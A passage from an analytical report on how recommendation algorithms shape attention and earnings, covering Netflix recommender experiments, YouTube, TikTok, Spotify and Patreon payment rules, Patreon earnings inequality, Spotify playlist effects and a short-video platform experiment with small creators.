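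| Updated system instead of a frozen one (Aridor and colleagues) | Wider: 1.2% more titles each | Wider: HHI of plays down 1.2% |

### Why the middle tail gained

Aridor and colleagues explain their results with a model that has three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. A user's enjoyment of a title is the sum of its general popularity and the user's personal taste for it. The superstar is the most popular, but some users prefer one of the others. Each user is recommended one title, which makes it more attractive to them, and then watches one of the three or nothing.

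The recommender tries to identify each user's favourite and recommends the superstar when it can't. This default is how the model represents popularity bias. The recommender therefore suggests the superstar both to people who like it best and to people whose favourite it has missed.

Suppose 50 percent of users like the superstar best, 35 percent the middle-tail title and 15 percent the long-tail title. The system correctly identifies 60 percent of the middle-tail fans but only 10 percent of the long-tail fans. After engineers improve it, it identifies 70 percent of the middle-tail fans and 12 percent of the long-tail fans.

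| Title | Users who like it best | Users who see it before the update | Users who see it after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 50% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Middle tail | 35% | 21.0% | 24.5% |
| Long tail | 15% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The superstar gets fewer recommendations even though nobody likes it less than before. Total viewing rises because some middle-tail fans who would have watched nothing when offered the superstar now see something they want.

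The model needs a reason why the system learns faster about the middle tail than about the long tail. Aridor and colleagues get one from shrinkage, the pull towards the average described earlier. The system scores a title as

score = general popularity + w × estimated personal taste

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is the precision of the taste estimate and σ² measures how much tastes vary,

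w = ασ² / (1 + ασ²)

The precision α is the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title, so better technology has the same effect as more data.

Suppose σ² is 1 and α is 1 for a middle-tail title and 0.1 for a long-tail title. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.09. If the technology becomes twice as good, they rise to 0.67 and 0.17. Suppose also that a user's estimated taste for the middle-tail title is 1.8 points above average, while their taste for the superstar is average and the superstar is 1 point more popular. Before the improvement, personal taste adds 0.9 points to the middle-tail title's score, less than the superstar's 1-point lead. Afterwards it adds 1.2, and the system recommends the middle-tail title. The same estimated taste for the long-tail title adds only 0.3 points even after the improvement, and that title is further behind the superstar in popularity.

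In this model, the middle tail gains most from improvements only when the recommendation technology is at an intermediate stage. When the technology is poor, improvements mostly help it match people with superstars. When it is very good, the middle tail has little left to gain and improvements start to help the long tail. Aridor and colleagues assume that Netflix is at the intermediate stage. The experiment's results are consistent with this assumption but don't test it independently, because the assumption almost directly implies the shift to the middle tail.

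The updates may also have worked in a way the model leaves out. Some of them changed how much weight the system gave to plays, viewing time and ratings. If hits attract many plays that people soon abandon, this could move recommendations away from hits without any better estimates of taste. Netflix tested all the updates together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The Netflix model also differs from Fleder and Hosanagar's in keeping the amount of data on each title fixed. A feedback loop could help the middle tail over time, since each additional play gives the system more data on a title it used to overlook. The loop would do little for long-tail titles that the system still doesn't show.

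### Ten years of better recommendations

Two months of updates can't show the effects of a decade of progress. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates those effects with a statistical model of what about two million American Netflix subscribers watched over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, the chance that someone plays a title depends on how well it fits their viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on where the title appears on the homepage.

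Recommenders often suggest things people would have watched anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's own taste. To do this, Zielnicki and colleagues used the random variation that Netflix's system creates when it explores. They also checked their model against an experiment with eight groups of about one million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

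The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, similar to Netflix's approach ten years ago | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
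| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Both older methods would make viewing much more concentrated, which supports the view that better recommenders spread attention. The size of the effect is less certain. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may be worse than the system Netflix actually had. But they also assume that people would trust bad recommendations as much as good ones, which probably makes the estimated losses in engagement too small.

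The last row can be roughly compared with the simulation by Calvano and colleagues, whose consumers also encountered products at random. A recommender at least doubled the HHI in that simulation, whereas Netflix's current system produces an HHI only about 2.6 percent higher than random recommendations would. One likely reason is that Netflix viewers can look for titles they already know about from friends, advertising or the news, so their choices are concentrated even when the homepage is random, while the simulated consumers knew nothing about the products beforehand. The quality of the recommender also matters, since matrix factorisation, the method used in the simulation, does much worse than the current system on Netflix.

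The Gini coefficient, which better reflects the position of the smallest titles, hardly changes in any of the three cases. Better recommendations have spread viewing among titles that already had a substantial audience, but the many titles that few people watch would fare about the same under any of these systems.

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. Showing a title to an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance is very low to begin with. This effect accounts for only 6.8 percent of the difference in the chance of watching between subscribers who get the recommendation and an average subscriber who doesn't. Another 51.3 percent comes from the system picking people who were already more likely to watch, and 41.9 percent from picking people who respond more strongly to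 the recommendation. The benefit of picking more responsive people was largest for moderately popular titles. More exposure is therefore worth much less to a title if it is poorly targeted.

### From Netflix to open platforms

Aridor and colleagues expect similar results on services that have no extra charge per item, a large catalogue, and recommendations that drive much of what people choose. They give music, books and social media as examples. They add that the results also depend on hits already reaching the right people, and on middle-tail items having enough data for better technology to use. The last condition is the hardest to meet on a platform where anyone can upload.

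An item of average popularity on an open platform such as YouTube may have as little data as the least-watched titles on Netflix, or less. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States. Its subscribers worldwide watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, which would be almost five million hours per title even if the worldwide catalogue had 20,000 titles. Calzolari and colleagues put the number of videos on YouTube at 26 billion. Open platforms also receive millions of new items a day, many of which people stop watching before the system has learned much about them.

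Percentile categories don't transfer well either. The top 5 percent of 7,000 titles is 350, while the top 5 percent of 26 billion videos is 1.3 billion. On the short-video platform that Hu, Huang and Zhang studied, about 99 percent of creators were small, so if "superstar" meant the top 5 percent by followers, about four out of five superstars would be small creators.

*Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, by Tan and Netessine, shows why a claim about "the top" of a growing catalogue needs a precise definition. It analysed 100 million ratings that Netflix users gave to 17,770 films between 2000 and 2005, when Netflix was a DVD rental company. Demand for a fixed number of top titles, such as the top ten, fell over time, which suggests that attention was spreading. But the number of films with ratings grew fourfold, and the share of demand that went to the top 20 percent of them rose from 86 to 90 percent,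 which suggests that attention was concentrating. The study doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

Netflix also chooses which titles to license or commission, even the obscure ones, so its recommender doesn't have to sort through most of the material found on an open platform. It usually pays negotiated fees for titles, so additional plays may not bring their makers more money, at least not immediately. Where creators' pay depends on views, the same shift in attention would change incomes directly and might change what people make. A 60-day test with a given catalogue can't measure either effect.

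Everyone who worked on the Netflix experiment worked for Netflix at the time, and the companion study has six authors, five of whom had a financial stake in the company. The finding that its recommender increases both viewing and variety suits Netflix. Still, the main comparison is a randomised experiment with millions of people, and the researchers also reported less flattering results, such as a slight fall in the share of positive ratings and no real gain for the long tail.

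One result in the companion study hints that describing items by their content could help those with very little data. Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their model that described each title by its cast, genre and human-written tags instead of learning about it from viewing records. The version based on viewing records made better predictions with data from all two million users, but the version based on descriptions did better with fewer than about 30 percent of them. Netflix can pay people to tag several thousand titles, but a platform with billions of videos would need software to do most of that work.

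## How unequal are creators' earnings, and how much of that comes from ranking?

Unlike the makers of Netflix titles, most people who post on YouTube, TikTok or Spotify earn according to how much others watch or listen, so a skewed feed should produce skewed incomes. Platforms' payment rules also matter, and some would make incomes more unequal than views even without algorithmic ranking.

### How exposure becomes income

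Advertising is the most direct link between views and earnings. The platform sells adverts that run with a video and gives the creator a share of the proceeds, so twice the views bring roughly twice the money. Two videos with equal views can still earn different amounts, because advertisers pay more to reach some audiences than others.

With pooled royalties, a creator's income also depends on everyone else's audience. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of what it earns from music into royalty pools, one for each of its more than 180 markets. A track with 1 percent of all streams gets 1 percent of that month's pool, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. If the pool stays the same size while total listening doubles, a song with a steady 10,000 plays earns half as much.

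YouTube combines the two methods for viewers who pay for Premium instead of watching adverts. It sets aside 30 percent of net revenue from Premium, or 60 percent from the cheaper Premium Lite, and divides it according to what members watch. Creators receive 55 percent of the share allocated to their long-form videos and 45 percent of the share allocated to their Shorts, YouTube's short videos. For long-form videos, creators therefore receive 16.5 cents of each net Premium dollar and 33 cents of each net Premium Lite dollar.

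Bonuses reward particular behaviour. In October 2026, YouTube began an invitation-only pilot in six countries that pays a monthly bonus for a consistent upload schedule and more for views, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, somewhere between a bonus and an advertising share, pays for every thousand "qualified" views. The rate differs between videos, and TikTok (2024) announced a dashboard where creators can see the rate for each one. Social Media Today reported that the payment depends partly on originality, play duration, search value and engagement.

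In a sponsorship, a company pays a creator to promote a product, usually without going through the platform, and the two agree the price in private. Strauss and colleagues argue that the biggest deals go to a small group of superstars, which would make income rise faster than views.

Subscription income depends more on loyalty than on reach. Fans can subscribe through the platform, as with YouTube's channel memberships, or pay monthly for extra material through an outside service such as Patreon. Patreon's podcasters took in more than $629 million in 2025 and have about 7.6 million paying subscribers, according to heise online's article *Patreon*. That is about $83 a year per subscriber, or nearly $7 a month. If adverts bring in $2 per 1,000 views, one such subscriber earns a creator as much as about 3,450 views a month. A creator with a small, devoted audience can therefore earn more than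 one with many more views.

### Who gets paid at all

Creators must qualify before the platform pays them for views. The table shows the rules in force in December 2026 and the changes YouTube has announced.

| Type of income | Followers needed | Recent audience needed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube memberships and tips | 500 | 3,000 watch hours in a year or 3 million Shorts views in 90 days, plus 3 uploads in 90 days |
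| YouTube advertising and Premium shares, now | 1,000 | 4,000 watch hours in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days |
| The same, for new applicants from 1 February 2027 | 1,000 | 8,000 watch hours in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days |
| YouTube Shorts revenue, for all members from 1 February 2027 | No separate rule | 10 million Shorts views in the last 90 days |
| TikTok Creator Rewards | 10,000 | 100,000 views in 30 days |
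| Spotify recording royalties | None | 1,000 streams of the track in 12 months, plus an undisclosed minimum number of listeners |

YouTube's Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with channels, will double its watch-hour requirement for new applicants in February 2027. YouTube has confirmed that the 1,000-subscriber requirement will stay, and channels already in the programme will keep their place. YouTube lists the current requirements on its help pages, and a channel that meets them only qualifies for a review by the company.

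Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization*, reports that Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator product, said the company wants members to earn a meaningful income instead of "a few cents for that month". If the average view lasts five minutes, the old threshold of 4,000 hours is 48,000 views and the new one of 8,000 hours is 96,000. At $2 per 1,000 views, a channel would earn $96 a year at the old threshold and $192 at the new one, so a channel that narrowly misses the new threshold would lose less than $200 a year. YouTube may still show adverts on that channel's videos, because it reserves the right to run them on all content, and it pays no share to creators who haven't qualified.

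The new rule for Shorts could affect more people, because it also applies to existing members. A channel that falls below 10 million Shorts views in 90 days will stop earning from Shorts until it recovers. YouTube counts over 200 billion Shorts views a day, or about 18 trillion in 90 days. At most about 1.8 million channels could reach 10 million each, even if every view qualified and those channels split them equally. The programme has over 3 million members, though not all of them make Shorts. YouTube expects little effect on creators who already earn significant revenue from Shorts and plans to offer others new bonuses and incentives.

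Creators who qualify may still wait a long time for payment, because YouTube normally pays out only once a balance reaches $100. The channel that earns $96 a year would wait more than a year for its first payment. In October 2026, YouTube began testing a $20 minimum with randomly chosen creators in the United States, India and Indonesia (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold for creators*). With this minimum, the same channel would reach its first payment in its third month. The change affects when creators are paid, not how much they earn. Because YouTube chose the creators at random, it can measure whether earlier payment encourages small creators to keep posting.

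TikTok's Creator Rewards Program requires ten times as many followers as YouTube's advertising programme. Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program* lists the requirements in the table and adds that creators must live in one of seven countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, France or Brazil. The follower and view requirements were the same in September 2026, according to The Blog Herald's *TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program and YouTube’s new watch-hour wall* (2026). Only videos longer than a minute earn money, so a creator can qualify with shorter clips and earn nothing from them.

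Spotify's threshold applies to each track and includes a minimum number of listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. Before the threshold took effect in April 2024, tracks with between 1 and 1,000 streams a year earned an average of 3 cents a month, or tens of millions of dollars a year in total. At that rate, even a total of $20 million would require more than 55 million tracks. Much of this money never reached musicians, because distributors usually charge them $1 to $20 to withdraw it. Spotify now divides it among the remaining tracks by share of streams. This raises each track's royalties by 0.5 percent, so a track that earned $10,000 gains $50 and one that earned $10 gains 5 cents.

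The Blog Herald argues that the YouTube and TikTok rules both reduce the number of claims on a limited amount of advertising money, making each remaining claim worth more. Spotify's rule works exactly this way, but the argument fits long-form video on YouTube less well. Creators there earn a share of the revenue from adverts on their own videos, so when YouTube excludes a channel, it can keep that share instead of passing it on to other creators.

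### One hundred creators and $20,000

Suppose 100 creators get 10 million views in a month, and each 1,000 views earns $2. One star gets half the views, and the other 99 share the rest equally. The star earns $10,000. Each of the others gets about 50,500 views and earns about $101.

If the platform pays only creators with at least 100,000 views, the other 99 earn nothing. The Gini coefficient of income rises from 0.49 to 0.99, even though the ranking hasn't changed and the coefficient for views is still 0.49. The $10,000 that the 99 would have earned goes to the star if the platform divides a royalty pool among those who qualify. Otherwise, the platform keeps it.

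The platform then changes its ranking to move a tenth of all views from the star to the others. The star loses a fifth of their views and $2,000. Each of the others gains about 10,100 views, worth only about $20 because the star's loss is split 99 ways. With the threshold, they still earn nothing. If the platform instead gives the same million views to 20 of the 99, at 50,000 views each, those 20 pass the threshold and earn $201 each.

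| Payment rule and ranking | Star's income | Income of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | $10,000 | $101 each |
| Threshold, platform keeps the rest | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Threshold, pool goes to those who qualify | $20,000 | Nothing |
| No threshold, a tenth of views moved to all 99 | $8,000 | $121 each |
| Threshold, platform keeps the rest, a tenth of views moved to all 99 | $8,000 | Nothing |
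| Threshold, platform keeps the rest, a tenth of views moved to 20 creators | $8,000 | $201 each for 20, nothing for 79 |

Even if earnings were perfectly equal, each creator would get only $200 a month. When many people compete for limited money, ranking can change who earns it, but it can't provide everyone with a living. The example also assumes that people watch just as much after the change. If they like the other creators' videos less than the star's, total views and the $20,000 will both fall.

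### What is known about actual earnings

Data on creators' actual earnings are patchy, and some of the best come from a 2021 hack of Twitch, a live-streaming platform, that revealed what it had paid its streamers. Only 5 percent had made more than $1,000 in the previous year, according to Mic's *It turns out the creator economy is just the rich getting richer*. Three-quarters had made less than $128, and more than half had made less than $28, which was below Twitch's $100 payout minimum. *Monetization in online streaming platforms* (2023) also found high revenue inequality among the top 10,000 streamers from 2019 to 2021, a group that excludes almost everyone in Mic's bottom three-quarters.

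Patreon lets creators show their earnings publicly, which makes it easier to study. Hecker (2023), in *life in patreonia*, found that the median project with visible earnings made $25 a month and that the Gini coefficient was 0.84, higher than any country's Gini coefficient for income. The comparison with countries is loose because national figures usually cover all of a household's income, while many Patreon projects are hobbies or side jobs.

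Public earnings figures may also leave out most of the money, because Patreon creators can hide what they earn from tracking sites. Book and Sword's *Are 80% of Patreon Pledges Hidden?*, a post on a personal blog, compares one such site's data with figures from Patreon and from people close to it. The comparison suggests that the site recorded about a third of Patreon's business in 2019 and a fifth in 2023.

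The newest figures are mostly totals. More than 47,000 podcasters earned $629 million on Patreon in 2025, an average of about $13,400, but the average doesn't show how many earned close to nothing. In August 2026, YouTube announced the size of the Partner Program and predicted higher payments in 2027, but it didn't give a median income, the top 1 percent's share or the number of members who reach the payout minimum. TikTok reported in March 2024 that total creator revenue had risen more than 250 percent in six months compared with its old fund. The Blog Herald points out that this figure covers the whole pool, not individual creators' earnings.

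A researcher would need data on each creator's exposure, views and income from every source to work out how much earnings inequality comes from ranking. Platforms have the data on exposure and views, but only some of the data on income. Sponsorship contracts are private, so even the platforms don't know what their largest creators earn in total.

### Patreon incomes across six groups

Strauss and colleagues, whose copying model appeared earlier, tried to get around this lack of data by using Patreon earnings as a stand-in for attention on other platforms. Patreon does little to help people find new creators, so a creator's income there depends largely on the audience they have built elsewhere. The researchers took monthly earnings from 2018, 2021 and 2024 and grouped creators by the single outside platform they used: YouTube, Instagram, Twitch, Facebook or Twitter (now X). A sixth group used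 only Patreon. The comparison covers about 201,000 records over the three years.

They then fitted a power law to the earnings in each group. Low incomes rarely follow a power law, so they had to choose the income above which to fit it. They tried many starting points, found the best-fitting exponent above each, and kept the one where the fitted curve was closest to the data. With an exponent (α) of 2, the number of creators earning above a given threshold falls tenfold when the threshold rises tenfold. It falls about sixfold at 1.8 and about 22-fold at 2.35.

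The table gives the 2024 figures. The fifth column divides the mean by the median, which is a simpler measure of skew because a few very high incomes raise the mean but not the median.

| Outside platform | Creators | Median per month | Mean per month | Mean ÷ median | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 14,457 | $43 | $243 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Instagram | 20,876 | $53 | $216 | 4.1 | 1.84 |
| Twitch | 870 | $42 | $236 | 5.6 | 1.8 to 1.94 |
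| Facebook | 2,520 | $44 | $146 | 3.3 | 1.8 to 1.94 |
| None (Patreon only) | 37,961 | $55 | $307 | 5.6 | 2.24 |
| Twitter | 23,966 | $72 | $399 | 5.5 | 2.35 |

Groups with a lower α, meaning earnings were more concentrated at the top, also had lower median earnings. In the four groups linked to YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook, α generally fell over the years. In a 2025 version of the paper, Strauss and colleagues concluded that algorithms favoured top earners "at the expense of a 'middle class' of creators." In the version published in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in July 2026, they still describe an eroded middle class, but they call algorithms a plausible cause and add that audiences' willingness to pay, and how often each platform's users become patrons, may matter just as much.

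### From incomes back to the algorithm

The more cautious wording is justified, partly because α doesn't describe the same part of the distribution in each group. On YouTube, the power law starts at less than $70 a month and covers about 47 percent of creators. On Twitter, it starts at $2,114 and covers only about 5 percent. Comparing 1.8 with 2.35 therefore means comparing nearly half of YouTube's creators with a small group of top earners on Twitter. By the mean-to-median ratio, YouTube and Twitter are about equally skewed, and Instagram is less skewed than either despite having one of the lowest values of α. Most groups' highest earners also make less than the fitted law predicts, so a low α overstates concentration at the very top.

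The evidence that the middle lost out is weak too. The median for creators linked to YouTube was $44 in 2018 and $43 in 2024, while gains among top earners raised the mean from $199 to $243. The group also grew from 2,143 creators to 14,457. Newcomers usually have few patrons, so their arrival can hold down the median even if every existing creator earns more. On Twitter, α rose between 2021 and 2024, which should have helped the middle, but the median fell from $77 to $72. None of these medians is a middle-class income in the ordinary sense.

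Creators also choose their platforms. In 2024, adult content made up 58 percent of the Twitter group and 12 percent of the YouTube group, and audiences for adult content may be unusually willing to pay. On Patreon, earnings were most concentrated in animation and podcasts and more equal in music, comics and writing. If animators prefer YouTube and comic artists prefer Twitter, the concentration of earnings would differ between the two groups even if both platforms used the same algorithm.

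Patreon is a small part of most creators' income, and how much they rely on it depends on what other platforms pay. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding that only 2.55 percent of YouTube video descriptions contain a crowdfunding link. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere* studied about 8,400 video creators on Patreon between August 2017 and August 2018, after YouTube tightened its rules on content and advertising income in response to an advertiser boycott. Creators with a link to YouTube began to post more members-only material on Patreon than similar creators without one, and didn't cut back on free posts. Patreon earnings in the YouTube group therefore reflect YouTube's payment rules as well as its ranking. The earliest of Strauss and colleagues' three dates, 2018, falls within this period of adjustment.

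About 34.5 percent of the earnings records were missing. High earners were more likely to hide their income, so dropping the missing records would have made earnings look more equal than they were. Strauss and colleagues filled the gaps with a linear regression that predicts earnings from the number of paying members, total members, content category, year and whether the content is adult. The regression explains 78 percent of the variation in visible earnings, but its predictions are off by $81 on average, more than the median income in any group. The researchers consider this accurate enough because their results depend on the broad shape of the upper tail. That is reasonable for Twitter, where the tail begins above $2,000, but less convincing for YouTube, where it begins below the size of the average error. And if hidden accounts hold most of Patreon's money, as the figures on Book and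 Sword suggest, most of the earnings at the top of the distribution are the regression's estimates.

Three dates are too few to connect a trend to a particular change in an algorithm. The Twitch group had only 54 creators in 2018. If about half of them were in the tail, the margin of error on α would be more than ±0.3, larger than most of the differences between platforms. Instagram's group grew from 414 creators in 2018 to 14,589 in 2021, and its α then fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. Strauss and colleagues note that this fall coincided with Instagram's shift towards algorithmic recommendation. Instagram had ranked its main feed by algorithm since 2016, though, so the shift can only mean the later increase in posts from accounts that people didn't follow. The 2024 estimate is also one of the few that change noticeably with the statistical method. Twitter's α rose even though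 the platform gave its recommended feed more prominence in 2023.

The copying model can't produce the lowest values of α either. In its formula, an α of 2.35 means 26 percent of attention goes to creators at random (γ = 0.26). An α of 1.8 gives a γ of −0.25, which is impossible because a share can't be negative. Strauss and colleagues interpret values around 2, the model's lower limit, as a sign of very little exploration.

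One way to make the model fit the earnings data is to assume that income rises faster than attention. With γ close to 0, about a tenth as many creators get ten times the attention. For income to have an α of 1.8, creators with ten times the attention would have to earn about 18 times as much, or about 24 times as much if γ were 0.1. Part of the inequality would then come from how attention turns into money, not from how the platform distributes attention. The size of that part can't be estimated from Patreon data, which include earnings but not views.

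The creators who used only Patreon are the closest group in the data to one without a recommender. Their α of 2.24 is higher than YouTube's, but their mean income is still 5.6 times the median, almost the same ratio as YouTube's. Some of them may have audiences on platforms they didn't link to, so they aren't a clean comparison group. Still, their earnings suggest that considerable inequality would remain without a social platform's ranking system. Strauss and colleagues conclude that separating the effect of algorithms from other causes would take data on the same creators as they switch platforms, or on a sudden algorithm change unrelated to the creators.

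## What happens when a platform shows some creators more and others less?

Strauss and colleagues could not change a platform's ranking while keeping everything else the same, but platforms can, and a few have let researchers study the results. On Spotify, researchers can also use public data, because an editor's decision to add a song to a playlist can multiply its exposure overnight.

### A place on Today's Top Hits

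In 2017, Today's Top Hits was Spotify's most-followed playlist, with 50 songs and 18.5 million followers. Spotify employees pick songs they expect to succeed, usually after trying them on smaller playlists. These songs would therefore get more streams than others even if the playlist had no effect.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, used timing to separate the effect of playlists from a song's own appeal. A song's appeal usually changes gradually, but its exposure jumps on the day it joins a big playlist. When Spotify added "What Ifs" by Kane Brown to Today's Top Hits on 5 October 2017, the combined following of the playlists that carried the song rose from 11.6 million to 29.2 million, and its daily streams in the United States rose by about 100,000. When Spotify removed the song on 2 November, the combined following fell from 30.8 million to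 10.8 million, and its daily streams fell by about 100,000.

Aguiar and Waldfogel made the same comparison for the songs they could track in the daily top 200 charts of 26 countries. They knew the day a song joined the playlist but not the hour, so they compared its streams two days before with its streams one day after. On average, a song gained about 285,000 worldwide streams a day when it joined and lost about 234,000 when it left. They multiplied the midpoint, about 260,000, by the 74 days a song typically stayed and got 19.4 million extra streams, almost a quarter of the total for an average song on the playlist.

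They valued these streams at $116,000 to $163,000, based on payments of $6 to $8.40 per thousand. In a later summary of the work, Aguiar and Waldfogel used a more recent rate of about $4, which lowers the value to about $77,000. The number of streams is more reliable than the dollar value, which depends on what Spotify pays in a given year.

Both halves of the estimate may be somewhat too high. Songs were already gaining streams when editors added them, and editors probably tend to drop songs that are fading. Other playlists sometimes added a song at about the same time and caused part of the jump. But gradual trends can't easily explain changes this large within three days, and streams kept climbing for a couple of days after the researchers stopped counting. The estimate's size is also plausible. If all the playlist's followers had listened to nothing else, each song would have gained about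 2.6 million streams a day, ten times what Aguiar and Waldfogel found.

The gain to one song is mostly a loss to others. Today's Top Hits has 50 places, so a song that joins usually replaces one that leaves. Since Spotify's royalties come from a pool, most of the extra money comes out of other rights holders' shares unless the playlist attracts new subscribers. Aguiar and Waldfogel looked for benefits outside Spotify by tracking the iTunes download chart positions of 82 of the songs. These positions got slightly worse after the songs joined the playlist, so there was no sign of extra sales.

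Spotify's second most-followed playlist, the Global Top 50, lists the 50 most-streamed songs of a recent day, with no editors involved. It is therefore a pure popularity ranking of the kind that Salganik and Watts tested on 48 unknown songs. The effect of being listed is easy to isolate at the cut-off, because the 51st song is almost as popular as the 50th but does not appear. Around that point in the chart, streams normally fall by about 2 percent with each step down, but they fall by about 6 percent between 50th and 51st. A place on the list therefore adds roughly 4 to 5 percent to a song's streams, or about 3 million over the 51 days that a song typically spends there. Popularity ranking does make songs more popular on a real platform, but for these songs the gain is only about 3 percent of their total streams. They were already among the most popular in the world, and listeners had many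 other ways to find them.

### New artists on New Music Friday

Today's Top Hits mostly promotes songs that are already doing well. New Music Friday is a better test of whether promotion helps newcomers. Spotify publishes a separate edition for each country every week, with 50 songs that are usually new. In 2017, about 17 percent of these songs later reached the daily top 200 in at least one of the 26 countries, compared with 2 percent of all songs Spotify added that year.

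Some of that difference comes from the editors' judgement. New songs have no earlier streams to compare with, so Aguiar and Waldfogel compared countries. In one week of December 2017, a song by the Wombats was 20th on the Canadian list and 37th on the American one. If Canadians and Americans have similar tastes, and songs do better in the country where they rank higher, the higher rank is probably the reason.

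In the raw data, songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely than songs in 50th place to reach their country's top 200. Comparing each song only with itself in other countries shrank the gap to just under 50 points, so roughly 30 points of the raw gap came from editors recognising songs that would have succeeded anyway. The effect of position fell quickly down the list, to about 18 points for tenth place and 4 for twentieth.

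The comparison would be misleading if editors ranked songs by real differences in taste between countries. To check, Aguiar and Waldfogel repeated the analysis within groups of countries that share a language, and again without domestic music, which does better at home for separate reasons. They also used differences in market size. Big music markets produce more domestic songs, which editors favour, so a foreign song tends to rank lower there whatever its appeal. Rank therefore varies with market size in a way that has little to do with local taste. All three checks produced similar results, although the last was much less precise.

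The 670 artists who had released nothing before 2017 gained about as much from a high place on New Music Friday as established artists did. Songs leave the list after a week, but those from the top ten places were still more likely to be in the charts 100 days later. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams, and fifth place about 2.1 million.

This is good evidence that a platform can launch an unknown artist, and *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (2021), the version published in the Journal of Industrial Economics, reaches the same conclusion about Spotify's power. However, very few artists benefited. The researchers detected little gain for songs ranked 11th to 30th, so most of the benefit went to the top ten of the 50 songs on the list.

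### Independent labels' share of promotion

Universal, Sony and Warner account for most recorded music sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that in 2017 most places on Spotify's biggest global playlists went to songs from these major labels, while just over half of the songs on New Music Friday came from independent labels. In *Platform Power Struggle* (2024), Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen followed 3,267 new-music playlists from 2017 to early 2020 to see how the balance changed.

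When each playlist place is weighted by the playlist's number of followers, independent labels' share of promotion on Spotify rose from 38 percent at the end of 2017 to 55 percent a little over two years later. One reason is that Spotify had more room to experiment, as the number of places on the playlists roughly doubled, from 115,000 to 237,000. The number of independent songs added to a playlist for the first time each week also doubled, to about 4,000, while the number from major labels stayed below 1,000. The additional trials uncovered more independent songs that people wanted to hear. This kind of exploration does much less harm on a streaming service than on radio, where everyone listening has to sit through a song that doesn't work.

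Only 0.14 percent of the independent songs reached Spotify's global top 200 within a year, compared with 2.09 percent of the major-label songs, a difference of about 15 times. A major-label song was 9 to 13 times as likely as an independent one to reach a major-label playlist with a large following, which is roughly in proportion to that difference in success. It was only about twice as likely to reach a large playlist run by Spotify or another curator.

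Aguiar and colleagues conclude that Spotify favoured independent music, at least compared with the major labels' playlists. Those playlists are not a neutral benchmark, because the labels have reasons to promote their own songs. A song's chart position is also an imperfect measure of how much promotion it deserved, because it depends partly on promotion.

Spotify had a financial reason to favour independent music. Its contracts are confidential, but people in the industry generally believe that major labels negotiate higher royalties. Aguiar explains in a University of Zurich article that offering more independent music lets Spotify both lower its costs and serve its users. A platform's commercial interests can therefore favour less established suppliers, although they could work against them if costs or contracts changed.

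Some independent artists are stars, so being on an independent label doesn't make someone a small creator. For artists who aren't stars, most playlists seem to be worth little. In the study, an additional 1,000 playlist followers brought a song about 6.6 more streams a day, so a playlist with 100,000 followers would bring about 660. At $4 per thousand streams, that is less than $3 a day. Even this may be too high for an unknown artist, because the researchers could observe streams only for songs in the global top 200.

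### Hiding half of small creators' videos

Playlists show everyone the same songs in the same order, but a personalised feed is harder to study from outside because researchers can't see who saw what. Hu and colleagues used records from two randomised experiments by the Asian short-video platform described earlier. Together, the experiments tested how small creators affect viewers and how additional exposure affects small creators. As before, small creators are those who had never reached 1,000 followers.

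In the first experiment, from 2 to 12 December 2022, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool its recommender could draw on for about 4.5 million viewers, and kept the usual pool for another 9.1 million. Neither viewers nor creators knew about the test. Watch time was 0.33 percent higher for viewers with the reduced pool. This effect is only just statistically significant, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.6 percent.

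The recommender did better with fewer videos to choose from, which would not have happened if it had ranked perfectly for watch time, because it would already have left out any video that reduced it. Either the platform was deliberately giving small creators more exposure than their watch time justified, as exploration requires, or its predictions of how much people would watch their videos were too high. In both cases, its feed favoured stars less than one built purely for short-term watch time would have.

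Hu and colleagues attribute the result to quality. Viewers watched at least 90 percent of a video in 15.7 percent of views for small creators and 36.0 percent for other creators. Lower quality is probably part of the explanation, but the system also has less data on small creators, so it may be showing their videos to the wrong people. Either problem would lower the completion rate, so these figures can't be used to separate the two.

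The effect differed between viewers. When the platform removed small creators' videos, less active viewers watched more, while the most active 1.8 percent watched slightly less, by roughly 0.1 percent according to the published estimates. That small group accounted for about 42 percent of all watch time. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. The fall among the most active viewers is not significant by itself, at about one and a half standard errors from zero, so it is safer to conclude that they didn't share in the increase than that they watched less.

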